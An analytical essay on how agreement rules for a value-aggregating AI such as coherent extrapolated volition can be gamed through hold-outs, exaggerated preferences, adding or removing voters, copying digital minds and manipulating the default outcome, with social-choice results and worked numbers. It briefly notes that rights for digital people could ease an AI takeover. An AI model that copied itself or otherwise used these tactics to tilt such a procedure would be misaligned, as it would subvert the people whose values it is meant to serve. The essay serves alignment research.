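# Gaming agreement requirements in AI systems that act on shared human values

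## How an AI that waits for agreement works, and where it can be gamed

Under some proposals, a very capable AI system would work out what people value and act only where those values coincide. The best-known is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. Requiring agreement keeps the AI from overruling people, but it also gives power to anyone who can withhold agreement, exaggerate a disagreement or change whose values count.

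In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be. Another example shows why the last condition matters. Fred plans to kill a man called Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, though he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. An AI that could detect all this would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would recoil from the plan. Yudkowsky adds that the AI should extrapolate people as they would grow up together, arguing with and influencing one another, since nobody forms their values in isolation.

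The AI does this for every living human, compares the results, and acts only where the extrapolated wishes coincide. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement with notes by Yudkowsky, gives two examples. Nearly everyone, however well informed, would want not to be killed by another AI turning all available matter into paperclips, so a CEV system would prevent that. People would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the system would leave that choice alone. The procedure doesn't force wishes to agree, and Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing in this sense. He would rather have the attempt fail visibly and safely than have the AI guess.

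Nobody has built such a system. Yudkowsky's essay describes a goal, not how to engineer it, and the Arbital page treats CEV as far too hard for anyone's first advanced AI. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a fixed floor of honesty and competence in AI, objects that CEV gives no standard of correctness until someone has solved the whole extrapolation problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. A similar ideal still appears in the document Anthropic published in January 2026 on the values of its Claude models. Anthropic hopes that, if there is no universal ethics but there is a "basin of consensus" that humanity's moral traditions would grow into, Claude will be good by the standard of that basin.

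Current training methods do not wait for agreement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers then train the model to give the kind of answer that scores well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under idealised conditions the standard scoring method ranks answers as the Borda count does. In this voting rule, an option earns a point for each rival that a voter places below it. The rule favours answers that most raters find tolerable. It always produces a ranking, however badly the raters disagree, whereas an agreement requirement can yield no result.

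### Why anyone would require agreement

Yudkowsky wants a powerful AI to wait for agreement partly because its programmers have no special right to settle humanity's future. If the AI acts only on wishes that people share, the programmers cannot impose their own.

His other reason is about conflict. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building such an AI and are honestly afraid of getting it wrong, and he asks what advice he would want them to follow. "Extrapolate only my side" is useless because they would never follow it. They might follow "Extrapolate everyone", which is also the advice they would give him, so he takes it himself. The Arbital page makes a similar point with two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither will let the other write his number into the AI, and neither would be happy with a figure halfway between, but both can accept an AI that works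 out the mass from the evidence.

According to the same page, this kind of agreement is easier to reach before the AI has produced an answer. I think that point deserves more weight than the page gives it.

The physicists can agree because neither knows what the AI will find. Someone who knows how the counting works and can foresee that the count will go against them has a reason to interfere with it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same problem in feedback training, where raters who understand the aggregation rule can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

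Yudkowsky also wanted the system to be slow to approve actions and responsive to any objection, so that agreement would be easier to block than to create. This caution is sensible when actions may be irreversible, but it also makes obstruction easy.

### The parts of an agreement rule

An agreement rule is the whole procedure for deciding whether there is enough agreement for the AI to act. It needs an extrapolation base, which is the set of people or other minds whose values the AI extrapolates and counts. CEV's base is all living humans. The rule also needs a measure of agreement and a default outcome, which is what happens if the required agreement does not appear. "The AI does nothing" is one possible default, and even that suits some people better than others. The rule may also allow bargaining before the decision, in which people, or simulated delegates speaking for them, trade concessions.

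Most of the argument about such rules is about how to measure agreement. Under unanimity, the AI acts only if nobody in the base objects. Under a supermajority rule, it acts only if a fixed share above one half agrees. Under weighted coherence, it acts only if support outweighs opposition, counting how strong and clear people's views are as well as how many people hold them. This last rule is the closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind, since he denied that coherence was a simple majority vote. Welfare economics offers a separate argument for counting strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports Brighouse and Fleurbaey's result that when some people have more at stake than others, total welfare is highest if votes are weighted in proportion to what each voter stands to gain or lose.

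Suppose the base is 100 people and the AI has one proposal, which would leave each of them 10 units better off than the default. Unanimity requires all 100 to be in favour, and a two-thirds rule requires 67. Weighted coherence requires total support of at least twice total opposition, and each person starts with strength 1. The factor of two is only an illustration. Yudkowsky called the quantities behind his account ad hoc and gave no formula, so whoever builds a weighted rule has to pick a number.

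If everyone answers honestly, support is 100, opposition is zero, and the AI acts under all three rules. The group gains 1,000 units. Nobody has a real objection, so if the proposal fails or anyone receives more than 10 units, the cause is gaming. The rules give different results once some of the votes change.

| Votes | Unanimity | Two thirds | Weighted coherence, all at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
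| 100 for | acts | acts | acts |
| 99 for, 1 against | default | acts | acts |
| 67 for, 33 against | default | acts | acts |
| 66 for, 34 against | default | default | default |
| 40 for, 20 against, 40 indifferent | default | default | acts |

When everyone takes a side with equal strength, weighted coherence and the two-thirds rule switch at the same point. They differ when some people are indifferent, because the two-thirds rule counts those people as missing support and weighted coherence leaves them out.

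### Why honesty is safe with two fixed options

Suppose now that nobody can amend the proposal or the default, and that each person votes yes or no. Consider one voter under the two-thirds rule. If 67 or more of the other 99 people vote yes, the AI acts however she votes, and if 65 or fewer do, the default stands. Her vote matters only when exactly 66 of them vote yes. In that case a yes brings the proposal and a no brings the default, so she should vote for the one she prefers. An honest vote therefore never gives her a worse result than a dishonest one, and she doesn't need to know how the others will vote. The same argument holds for any other threshold, including 100.

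The technical name for this property is strategy-proofness. Lahiri and Pramanik (2017), in *On Strategy-proof Social Choice between Two Alternatives*, call a rule strategy-proof if each person always finds the outcome of reporting truthfully at least as good as the outcome of reporting anything else, whatever the others report. They also prove a converse, that any strategy-proof rule for two options that can produce either outcome and treats all voters alike must be a quota rule, with a provision for what happens when many voters are indifferent. The quota may vary, within limits, with the number of people who take a side. This family includes unanimity with the status quo as default, and rules that require a fixed margin of yes votes over no votes. It also includes weighted coherence, but only while every strength stays fixed at 1.

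A unanimity rule that requires everyone to be in favour is safe for honest voters but can block a good proposal. If 99 people support the proposal and one is indifferent, the group is left with the default, even though acting would have hurt nobody. Letting the AI act unless somebody objects is just as safe for honest voters and avoids this problem. Anyone who specifies unanimity should say which version they mean. Under either version, an indifferent voter is easy to influence because she loses nothing by voting as a friend asks.

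The result also assumes that each voter knows which outcome she prefers. This may not hold for jurors, who all want a correct verdict but have different evidence about what it is. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who vote strategically under unanimity. A juror's vote decides the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict, and those votes are themselves evidence of guilt, so it can make sense for her to vote guilty against her own evidence. When jurors reason like this, a unanimity requirement can produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may rise with the size of the jury. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put groups of three and six people in a comparable position. Under unanimity, a large fraction of them voted for the equivalent of conviction when their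 private information pointed to innocence, though the theory predicted group verdicts less well than individual votes.

Ordinary people voting on whether an AI's plan is safe would be in much the same position as those jurors, but fully extrapolated people would not, at least in principle, because the AI gives them all the same facts before it counts their votes.

### What opens a rule to gaming

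Outside the jury problem, then, a false vote can help only when the rule departs from two fixed options and plain votes. The most familiar departure is to allow concessions. Under unanimity, a person who votes no on a fixed proposal loses her own 10 units and everyone else's. If the proposal can change in response, she can use her no vote to demand more. A hold-out is someone who would gain from a proposal but withholds consent to extract a concession. The other 99 people stand to lose 990 units in total, so a hold-out who demands 50 is asking each of them for about half a unit, and giving that up looks better than losing 10.

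The honesty result no longer holds once there is a third option. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that always pick a single winner, accept any ranking from any voter and can choose among at least three outcomes. Every such rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards a false ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia article gives an example with 15 voters, four options and the Borda count, which is the rule that feedback training resembles. With honest rankings, option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. If one voter who truly ranks x second and z third instead puts x first and z last, x wins by 52 to 51.

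An AI that puts plans to a yes-or-no vote one at a time can still be gamed, because people can vote down a good plan in the hope that a better one comes next. The encyclopedia article notes that voters often lack the information or computing power to find a lie that would benefit them. This limits gaming somewhat in human elections, but less where voters have capable AI advisers.

Counting how strongly people feel creates another way to game the requirement, because people can gain influence by exaggerating. Suppose ten of the 100 people oppose the proposal at strength 5 and the other 90 support it at strength 1. Opposition is then 50 and support is 90. Support needs to reach 100, so the ten opponents block a proposal that everyone else wants.

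Other attacks change the base without altering anyone's answers. An attacker can add opponents or remove supporters, and under unanimity, adding one person who objects is enough to prevent agreement. Voting researchers call this control. *Coalition Tactics* (2026) treats it as a budgeting problem for parliamentary elections, where each voter has a price for being added or deleted. The problem is to determine whether an organiser can reach a chosen result within a given budget.

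A rival can also manipulate the default. If a plan would leave a person 5 units worse off than the default, she honestly votes no. But if a rival lowers her default by 10 units before the vote, the same plan leaves her 5 units better off than the default, and she honestly votes yes.

### Lying, changing and rewriting

People who game an agreement rule may misreport a value, actually change it, or change the rule or the base. In *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006) make a similar distinction for ordinary elections between manipulation, where voters misstate their preferences, bribery, where an outsider pays voters to change their votes, and control, where the organisers alter who votes or what the options are. Bribery corresponds only loosely to changing a value, because a bribed voter may privately keep her old opinion.

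Misreporting is the form of gaming that CEV seems best able to defeat. Yudkowsky's system might work from a complete readout of each person's brain state, in which case the AI would not need to rely on what people report.

A readout of people's minds does not protect against entrenchment, which means really coming to hold a value more strongly or rigidly, or causing others to, in a way that adds weight under the rule. The AI finds a sincere conviction because the person now has one. Yudkowsky touched on this temptation in 2004 but did not pursue it. He wrote that he would like his own choices to play some part in the extrapolation, though not so transparently as to "tempt me to manipulate my extrapolated vote".

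CEV partly allows for changing its own rule. Yudkowsky presents it as a starting procedure that is first meant to find out what procedure people would prefer. Later in the same essay he makes his coherence rules optional, because he worries that requiring near-unanimity would lock in the programmers' first attempt. He would let a sufficiently strong win rewrite the procedure outright. That addresses the lock-in, but a group able to win once at that level can set the terms of every later decision.

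The honesty result covers only misreporting. It compares a person's true report with a false one while holding her preferences, the other voters and the voting rule fixed. If one of the 100 members has taught herself to detest the proposal, she votes no honestly, and under unanimity her vote blocks it.

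## Deciding whose values are counted

A group that cannot persuade the existing members of the extrapolation base can try to change the membership. Whether it wants to add or remove members, and which ones, depends on the agreement rule.

If an AI needs unanimous agreement to act, each person added to the group whose values are counted is another possible veto. Anyone who wants the AI to do nothing therefore gains by widening the group, even if the new people aren't allies, and anyone who wants it to act gains by narrowing it. If each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting to a proposal, it passes about 90% of the time with 100 people, about 37% of the time with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000.

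Under the two-thirds rule, the AI acts when there are at least two supporters for every opponent, so either side can change the outcome by adding people. Suppose 10 of 100 people oppose a proposal and bring in k allies. They block it once (10 + k)/(100 + k) > 1/3, which takes 36 allies. Now suppose 30 of the 100 want the AI to do something harmful and the other 70 oppose it. The 30 get their way once (30 + k)/(100 + k) ≥ 2/3, which takes 110 allies. Either group could also remove people from the other side or convert them.

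| Method | People needed for 10 opponents to block | People needed for 30 supporters to force action |
|---|---|---|
| Add allies | 36 | 110 |
| Remove people from the other side | 71 | 55 |
| Convert people from the other side | 24 | 37 |

One opponent counts as much as two supporters. People who want to block an action therefore gain more by adding opponents than by removing supporters, and people who want to force it do best by getting opponents excluded. A reviewer who is mainly worried about forced action should look most closely at the grounds for excluding people.

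Weighted coherence gives the same figures unless the newcomers feel strongly, in which case fewer are needed. For example, eight added opponents at strength 5 can block a proposal that would otherwise take 36 to block.

### Births, converts and copies

Births are a slow way to gain votes. If the ten opponents grow in number by 2% a year while everyone else's numbers stay the same, they take about 77 years to reach the 46 they need, and children do not always keep their parents' views. Conversion takes the fewest people and is hard to forbid, because any honest campaign also tries to persuade people. Extrapolation should filter out converts who would change their minds if they knew more, but it will still count those who would keep their new view.

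Digital minds could multiply much faster. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a future AI system could be a person in the political sense without being able to feel anything, provided it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life. They don't think current systems qualify. They note that such a person could split into any number of duplicates at will and merge them again.

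If the ten opponents could do this, three rounds of doubling would give them 80 votes, more than the 46 they need. Three rounds would also give the 30 supporters of the harmful action 240 votes, more than the 140 they need. Even one person facing 99 others could block action after six rounds and force it after eight.

A sybil is a fake or duplicate identity counted as a separate person. It is unclear whether a copied mind is a sybil, because each copy might be a real person who sincerely holds the view it was copied with. A ban on fraud does not settle this question, so the designer has to decide whose values to count.

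### The case for counting everyone alive

Arbital defends basing CEV on the values of all living humans as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

One argument on the page against including mammals is that doing so might build a mistake into the AI, whereas if mammals do deserve a say, extrapolated humans would realise this and give them one. Another is that extrapolated animals might want appalling things, such as a world in which they rule over other, suffering animals. But the page acknowledges that the AI's builders could use both arguments to leave out everyone except themselves. The remaining argument is political. Other humans can support the project, tolerate it or be angry at being left out, and animals cannot.

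The page treats intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe in the same way. It also leaves out the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, because they cannot complain and a supermajority of extrapolated people could still decide to include them. It includes small children, uncontacted tribes and people frozen in the hope of revival, even though they cannot complain either. It does so because ignoring them would be unkind, they will live in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might object, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

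These answers do not fit together very well. If being unable to protest is a reason to leave out mammals, it is also a reason to leave out infants, so the argument depends heavily on "everyone alive" being the obvious limit.

A commenter on the Arbital page argues that people would disagree about whose values to count and how to weight them. One person might want equal weight for each living human, while another might want it for every creature whose values the AI could extrapolate. A rich person might want weight to follow present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The commenter adds that if the aim is to avoid conflict, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to fight the project. Equal weights give almost every researcher, investor and regulator a reason to fight it, because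 they would lose most of the influence they have now. A richer future does not remove the conflict, because many people care about what happens in the world as well as about their own lives.

The commenter is right that fairness alone does not pick out one weighting, but some weightings are easier to game than others. People could gain weight by buying influence if weight depends on influence, or by promising to have descendants if it depends on future descendants. Living humans are slow to produce and fairly easy to count. That is a better reason for using them than that they are the obvious choice, but it fails if "human" comes to include people running on computers.

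Arbital also considers a check in which people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, would approve or reject the result that the AI reached for everyone. This creates a second group whose values are counted, and people can buy a place in it because funding the project counts as contributing.

### Animals and digital minds

The case for a wider base starts by imagining a company that proposes to extrapolate the values of only its chief executive, or only men. Those people might, on reflection, care about everyone else as much as themselves, but few outsiders would accept the risk that they wouldn't. Animals and digital minds face a similar risk under a human-only base, and probably a larger one, given how humans treat farmed animals. The harm could also be enormous, because suffering digital minds would be easy to copy and their suffering might be hard to detect.

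On this view, the AI should extrapolate the values of every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, and should add new beings as they come into existence. The question of whom to include can't be left to extrapolated humans, because someone has to choose whose values to extrapolate before the extrapolation can start. Some animals might turn out to have strange or violent wishes, but their victims' wish not to suffer would count against those wishes.

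If the AI's goal were to satisfy whatever minds existed after it acted, it could create vast numbers of minds that were easy to please. The proposal prevents this by having the AI consult only the minds that exist at the time and letting them decide whether to create others. However, a member who can copy herself could still add to the group by doing so.

This seems a strong argument for protecting these beings, but giving each of them a vote raises the numerical problems described above. Under a unanimity rule, a single creature's objection would stop the AI. Under a two-thirds rule, the most numerous kinds of creature would decide, and a low bar for sentience would make it easy to produce voters. Arbital's alternative is to let humans who care about animals speak for them. If strength of feeling counts, a small group strongly opposed to cruelty should be able to prevent it when most people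 gain little from it.

Speaking through others may not be enough for a digital mind that resembles a human adult. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an AI called Emma, whose mind is like an ordinary person's. She cannot vote, own property or freely enter contracts, and the company that runs her does not let her form political views because it fears this would annoy users. This plausibly wrongs her, because someone with her capacities has a strong interest in having a say in the arrangements she lives under.

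A designer can take a middle course between ignoring Emma and counting every copy of her. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving digital people rights such as holding property, making contracts and suing humans who harm them, but warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would recognise artificial persons without assuming that rules written for humans apply to them unchanged. A designer could likewise protect a being from certain kinds of harm however the vote goes, and decide separately how much weight its values get.

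### What survives when people can vote twice

Suppose nobody can tell whether two votes came from the same person. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by casting extra votes, and it satisfies participation if nobody can gain by not voting. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every rule that has both properties and treats all options alike, including rules that use chance.

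With two options, the most responsive rule left follows the votes if they all agree and otherwise flips a fair coin. The only other rules sometimes ignore the votes and pick at random. With more than two options, the rule has to draw two at random and then choose between them in the same way.

Suppose a voting rule must give no one a reason to vote under a false name or to stay at home, and it chooses between two options, A and B. Once A has one vote, another vote for A cannot raise its chance of winning, or an A supporter would cast it under a false name. It cannot lower A's chance either, or an honest A supporter would do better to stay at home. Further votes for A therefore change nothing, and the same is true of B. The rule can respond only to whether each option has any votes. If both do, the result must be the same as with one vote each, and a rule that treats A and B alike must then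 give each an even chance. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that A wins only half the time even if 100 people prefer it and one prefers B.

An agreement rule can treat its two options differently because one of them is the default. No sensible designer would let a coin flip decide whether a powerful AI acts, but the designer can choose in advance what happens when the vote is split. A rule that then keeps the default gives everyone a veto, while a rule that then favors action lets any one person impose it.

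Fioravanti and Massó (2024), in *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences*, find the same two possibilities when people vote on several items at once. They assume that a voter who likes an item always prefers to have it, whatever else passes. If a rule is safe against both repeated and false votes, and leaves every combination of items possible, then for each item it must either accept it on a single vote or require everyone's vote. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, show that it is hard to avoid giving one option a special status. Even if voters can game the rule only by repeating their own vote or staying away, no rule can prevent both and treat all options alike without using chance.

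Unanimity has an advantage over the two-thirds rule and weighted coherence because nobody already in the base gains by copying herself. An objector already has a veto, and a supporter's copies cannot remove anyone else's objection. Unanimity is still vulnerable to outsiders, since one who wants to stop the AI needs to get only one identity admitted to the base.

### Making extra votes expensive

Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) suppose that getting one's preferred option is worth 1 and that each vote after the first costs c. When both of the two options have votes, their best rule gives each a 50% chance in a tie and raises the leader's chance by c for every vote it is ahead, up to 100%. If c is 0.15, an option that leads by three votes to two wins 65% of the time. Under this rule,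 a voter never gains more from an extra vote than it costs. Close results are rare in large electorates, so the rule almost always picks the option that most people prefer.

The rule fails if people share the cost of extra votes. Suppose two people favour A, two favour B, and c is again 0.15. If A's supporters each buy one extra vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.3 and spends 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that resists such groups, but it is much less responsive to voters' preferences. If c is 0.1 and each voter's chance of favouring A is between one third and two thirds, this second rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

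In the worked case, suppose each of the ten opponents stands to lose 10 units if the AI acts. If they pool their money, they would pay up to 100 units for the 36 extra identities they need, so each identity must cost more than about 2.8 units to deter them. A price above about 0.28 units would deter a single opponent who had to buy all 36 alone.

The benefit of Wagman and Conitzer's rule depends on c, the cost of an identity relative to the stakes. If the AI is about to settle humanity's future, the stakes are enormous, and copying a digital mind may cost very little. In that case c would be close to zero, and the rule would be hardly better than the coin flip.

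### Checking identities

Organisers can also check voters' identities. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, shows that they need not check everyone. In a majority vote that A is winning, they ask for proof of identity from one more A voter than there are votes for B. They then remove the votes of anyone who fails to respond and count again.

A similar check would work for the two-thirds rule. If 90 people vote for a proposal and 10 vote against it, the AI can act once 20 supporters are verified. If the vote is 90 to 46, all 46 opponents have to prove who they are before the default stands. If 36 of them are false names used by the other ten, the opponents can't block the proposal.

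Another approach uses social connections, because it is easy to create false accounts and link them to one another but hard to get strangers to link to them. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a procedure that starts from accounts known to be genuine and drops any account that connects to them only through a few others. The cutoff for "a few" must be at least the number of people who might conspire together. The procedure also drops real people with few connections, which is a serious fault when the base is meant to cover all of humanity. Uncontacted tribes, which Arbital explicitly includes, would be among the first people excluded.

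Some false names will probably get through anyway. Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012) assume in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* that an organiser can limit false names but not eliminate them, and look for elections that are still likely to produce the correct result. A designer can also choose an agreement threshold that tolerates a known share of false names. Neither measure helps much with copied minds. An identity check catches one person using several names, but each copy could have its own hardware and separate life, and would pass.

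### Choosing delegates that nobody can manipulate

If the base is very large, the AI could consult a small set of delegates instead of everyone. Can, Csóka and Ergin (2017), in *How to choose a non-manipulable delegation?*, study how to choose delegates for settings such as peace conferences. In their model, each person ranks a list of issues by priority, and the delegates are a selection of those rankings. Each person cares only about the delegate whose ranking is closest to her own. They look for a method under which no one can get a closer delegate by reporting a false ranking. They also require that delegates respect any priority everyone shares, that the method treat all rankings alike, and that two societies with the same delegation keep it if they merge.

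Only one family of methods meets these conditions. The organiser starts with the most popular ranking and sends it alone if its support reaches a set threshold, which must be above one half. Otherwise the organiser adds the next most popular ranking, checks their combined support against a higher threshold, and repeats this until a threshold is met. Each new threshold must close at least half the gap between the previous one and 100%. For example, if one delegate needs 60%, two need at least 80%. One delegate therefore leaves out less than half of the people, two less than a quarter, and three less than an eighth.

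Lying does not help because every delegate ends up with more support than all the excluded rankings combined. Even if everyone left out reported the same ranking, it would have less support than the weakest delegate, and the organiser would stop before reaching it.

This protects against false rankings but not against extra people, since the method depends only on shares of support. Suppose 60 of 100 people hold one ranking, 40 hold another, and a delegate needs 60% support to go alone. The majority's delegate then goes alone. If one member of the minority adds a copy of herself, the majority's share falls to 59.4% and the minority gets a delegate too.

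Can and colleagues consider only whether an opinion gets a seat among the delegates, not how much support it has. If the AI then required the delegates to be unanimous, every group with a seat would have a veto, however small the group, and people without a seat would have none. In one of their examples, the only delegate is a ranking with 55% support, so a unanimous delegation could speak for barely half of the people.

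### Fixing the base in advance

The simplest defence against groups adding members through births or copying is for the AI to count only people who existed on a cut-off date. The date must already have passed when the designers announce it, because a future date would start a race to create members. A cut-off date does not prevent groups from gaining members through conversion.

It also leaves open what happens when members die. If they drop out of the count, an attacker can remove opponents by killing them, and under the two-thirds rule, killing one opponent helps as much as adding two supporters. Counting everyone who was alive on the date, including those who have died since, removes that motive, but the AI would then need records good enough to extrapolate the values of the dead. The larger problem is that after a century, hardly anyone alive would be in the base.

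Fixed weights are more flexible. An original mind and all its copies could share one vote, so that copying gained nothing. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a similar fix for sharing profits. Suppose a venture needs three resources and one person owns two of them. The Shapley value, a standard formula, gives her half of the profit, but if she poses as two owners she gets two thirds. Dividing the profit by resource rather than by owner removes this gain, though in other cases it gives an owner a reason to hide a resource. A copied mind would have a similar reason to hide its origin and claim its own vote.

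Counting votes by lineage becomes harder to defend as copies grow apart. After many years, two copies may have little in common except their origin, and giving each a fraction of a vote starts to look like the wrong done to Emma. If minds from different lineages merge, the designer also has to decide how many votes the merged mind gets.

Fixed weights for nations or religions would stop them from competing for numbers. But if each group casts its whole weight as a bloc, narrow majorities within the groups gain a lot of power. If the 100 people are divided into ten equal groups that each decide by majority, and the AI may act when two thirds of the groups agree, six people in each of seven groups (42 in all) can force an action that the other 58 oppose. Five people in each of four groups (20 in all) can block one. Dividing each group's weight according to its members' votes avoids this. Under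 unanimity the weights don't matter, because any weight above zero is a veto.

A fixed base could still admit newcomers later if its members agreed, which is how Arbital would handle Szilard. Under the two-thirds rule, a narrow winning coalition could use this to secure its position. A coalition with 67 of the 100 votes loses its two-thirds majority if one member defects. If it admits 33 allies, it has 100 of 133 votes and can survive 11 defections. A higher threshold for admission than for ordinary decisions would make this harder. If admission required unanimity, one member could keep out every newcomer permanently, including someone like Emma.

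## Choosing what happens when there is no agreement

How much someone can gain by threatening a veto depends on what happens after a veto. Suppose the AI's proposal would give each person 10 units. If a veto would leave them with 9, nobody will give up more than 1 unit to avoid it, but if it would leave them with nothing, they might each give up almost all of the 10. Bargaining theorists call the outcome without a deal the disagreement point. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) say it matters so much because nobody will accept a deal that is worse for them than the disagreement point, and because a party that loses little when talks fail can hold out for more.

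Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, and they treat the theories as the bargaining parties. Since theories don't literally bargain, there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, so someone has to choose a disagreement point. The designer of a system like CEV faces much the same choice, because any bargaining takes place inside the AI.

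### Three possible defaults

CEV's default is that the AI does nothing about matters on which people's extrapolated wishes conflict. This favors people who can wait, because diseases, wars and rival AI projects continue in the meantime. A dying patient, for example, will have to make most of the concessions to reach agreement with someone healthy and wealthy.

The AI could instead guarantee that present arrangements continue, which differs from doing nothing because the AI would have to stop people from changing them. Suppose a proposal would leave a factory owner with 10 units. She votes yes if the AI would otherwise do nothing, because a competitor would then leave her with 4, but she votes no if the AI would otherwise protect her present position, which is worth 12. Guaranteeing present arrangements favours whoever has most when the guarantee takes effect, and it gives people a reason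 to seize what they can before then.

The last possibility is that one person chosen at random decides. Arbital gives a small-scale example in which two people ask for juice and there is no kind that both like. The helper should find a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, then flip a coin or do something similar to decide who wins. A lottery gives the rich and powerful no advantage. But while the loser in the juice example only gets a drink she is unenthusiastic about, nothing limits how bad the result of a lottery over humanity's future could be for the losers.

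### The parliamentary version of CEV

CEV's random default came from a proposal about moral uncertainty. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, imagined a parliament in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the probability a person assigns to it. The delegates bargain and then vote. If someone gives 10% probability to utilitarianism and 90% to egoism, the parliament mostly pursues self-interest, but the utilitarian delegates can give up influence on other issues to get what matters most to them, such as a donation to existential risk research.

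Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists could ignore the other delegates. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually always wins, which avoids the risk of a real lottery.

Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* and call the lottery "proportional chances voting". They distinguish it from picking a random dictator because the delegates bargain first and may all vote for a compromise. But if the bargaining fails, each delegate votes for her own favourite, and the delegates face the same odds as under a random dictator. They judge every deal against those odds.

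A lottery weighted by each party's share of the votes often works well as the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with one option worth 1 to the first party and 0 to the second, another worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and a compromise worth 0.7 to both. With equal votes, the lottery between the two extremes is worth 0.5 to each party, so both prefer the compromise. They still prefer it if the first party has 60% of the votes, since the lottery is then worth 0.6 to the first party and 0.4 to the second.

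In the parliamentary version of CEV, the delegates represent people instead of theories. Each living person has a simulated delegate who bargains for what that person would want after extrapolation.

### How the random default rewards cruelty

In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this default can give enormous power to people who want to harm others. Yudkowsky calls them "spoilants" and means people who really want the harm, rather than pretending to want it as a bargaining tactic. The term also covers people who bear no malice but whose favourite outcome would be terrible for everyone else.

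Suppose that 99 of 100 people would choose the same outcome, worth +1 to each of them, and that one man would choose an outcome worth −100 to each of the others. If each person has a 1% chance of deciding when there is no agreement, each of the 99 can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would prefer an outcome worth 0, so the man can demand that the AI use every resource as he wishes in exchange for not harming them.

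His bargaining power depends on how cruel he is. The table assumes that the group can divide the resources in any proportion and that the others' benefit shrinks in line with their share.

| What each of the others would get if the one decided | Others' default | Most they would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% |
| −1 | 0.98 | 2% |
| −10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| −50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| −100 | −0.01 | everything |

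In Cederborg's own scenario, the concession is itself a harm. A few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to punish them as severely as possible, but would accept a lesser punishment if it were guaranteed. Suppose there is one fanatic in 100 people and the maximum punishment is worth −10,000. Each heretic's default is 0.99 − 100 = −99.01, so the heretics would agree to a guaranteed punishment of −99. The fanatic could also divide them by offering to spare anyone who converts. If 50 of the 99 accept and vote with him, 51 people would vote to punish the other 49.

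The heretics give in only because they fear a lottery that will never take place. If they refused every deal, the good outcome would win by 99 votes to one. Telling the delegates how the vote really works would fix this, but Cederborg points out that any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Newberry and Ord argued that the parliament resists fanaticism, because a theory's power depends only on its probability and it can't gain influence by treating more decisions as high-stakes. That holds for the fanatic's own stakes, but Cederborg's fanatic gains power from the stakes he creates for other people. The danger was probably easier to miss when the delegates represented moral theories, since these rarely imply that each other's supporters should suffer.

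Yudkowsky accepts the objection as more than enough reason not to use this default. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

### Does the argument hold up?

One reply is that nobody would want such things after enough reflection, but whether that is true depends on what extrapolation does to cruel wishes. Another is that real fanatics are rare, so their votes count for little. Rarity does help, but the harm they need to threaten rises only in proportion to how rare they are. If a share p of people would inflict a harm of H on everyone else, and the good outcome is worth 1, they can take everything once H reaches (1 − p)/p. This threshold is 99 for one person in 100, 999 for one in 1,000 and about a million for one in a million.

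Milder cases may be more common. Cederborg imagines two animal-rights activists who sound exactly alike. One wants animals not to suffer, while the other wants well-informed people punished once he finds that they still choose to eat meat. The parliament would give the second activist more influence than the first.

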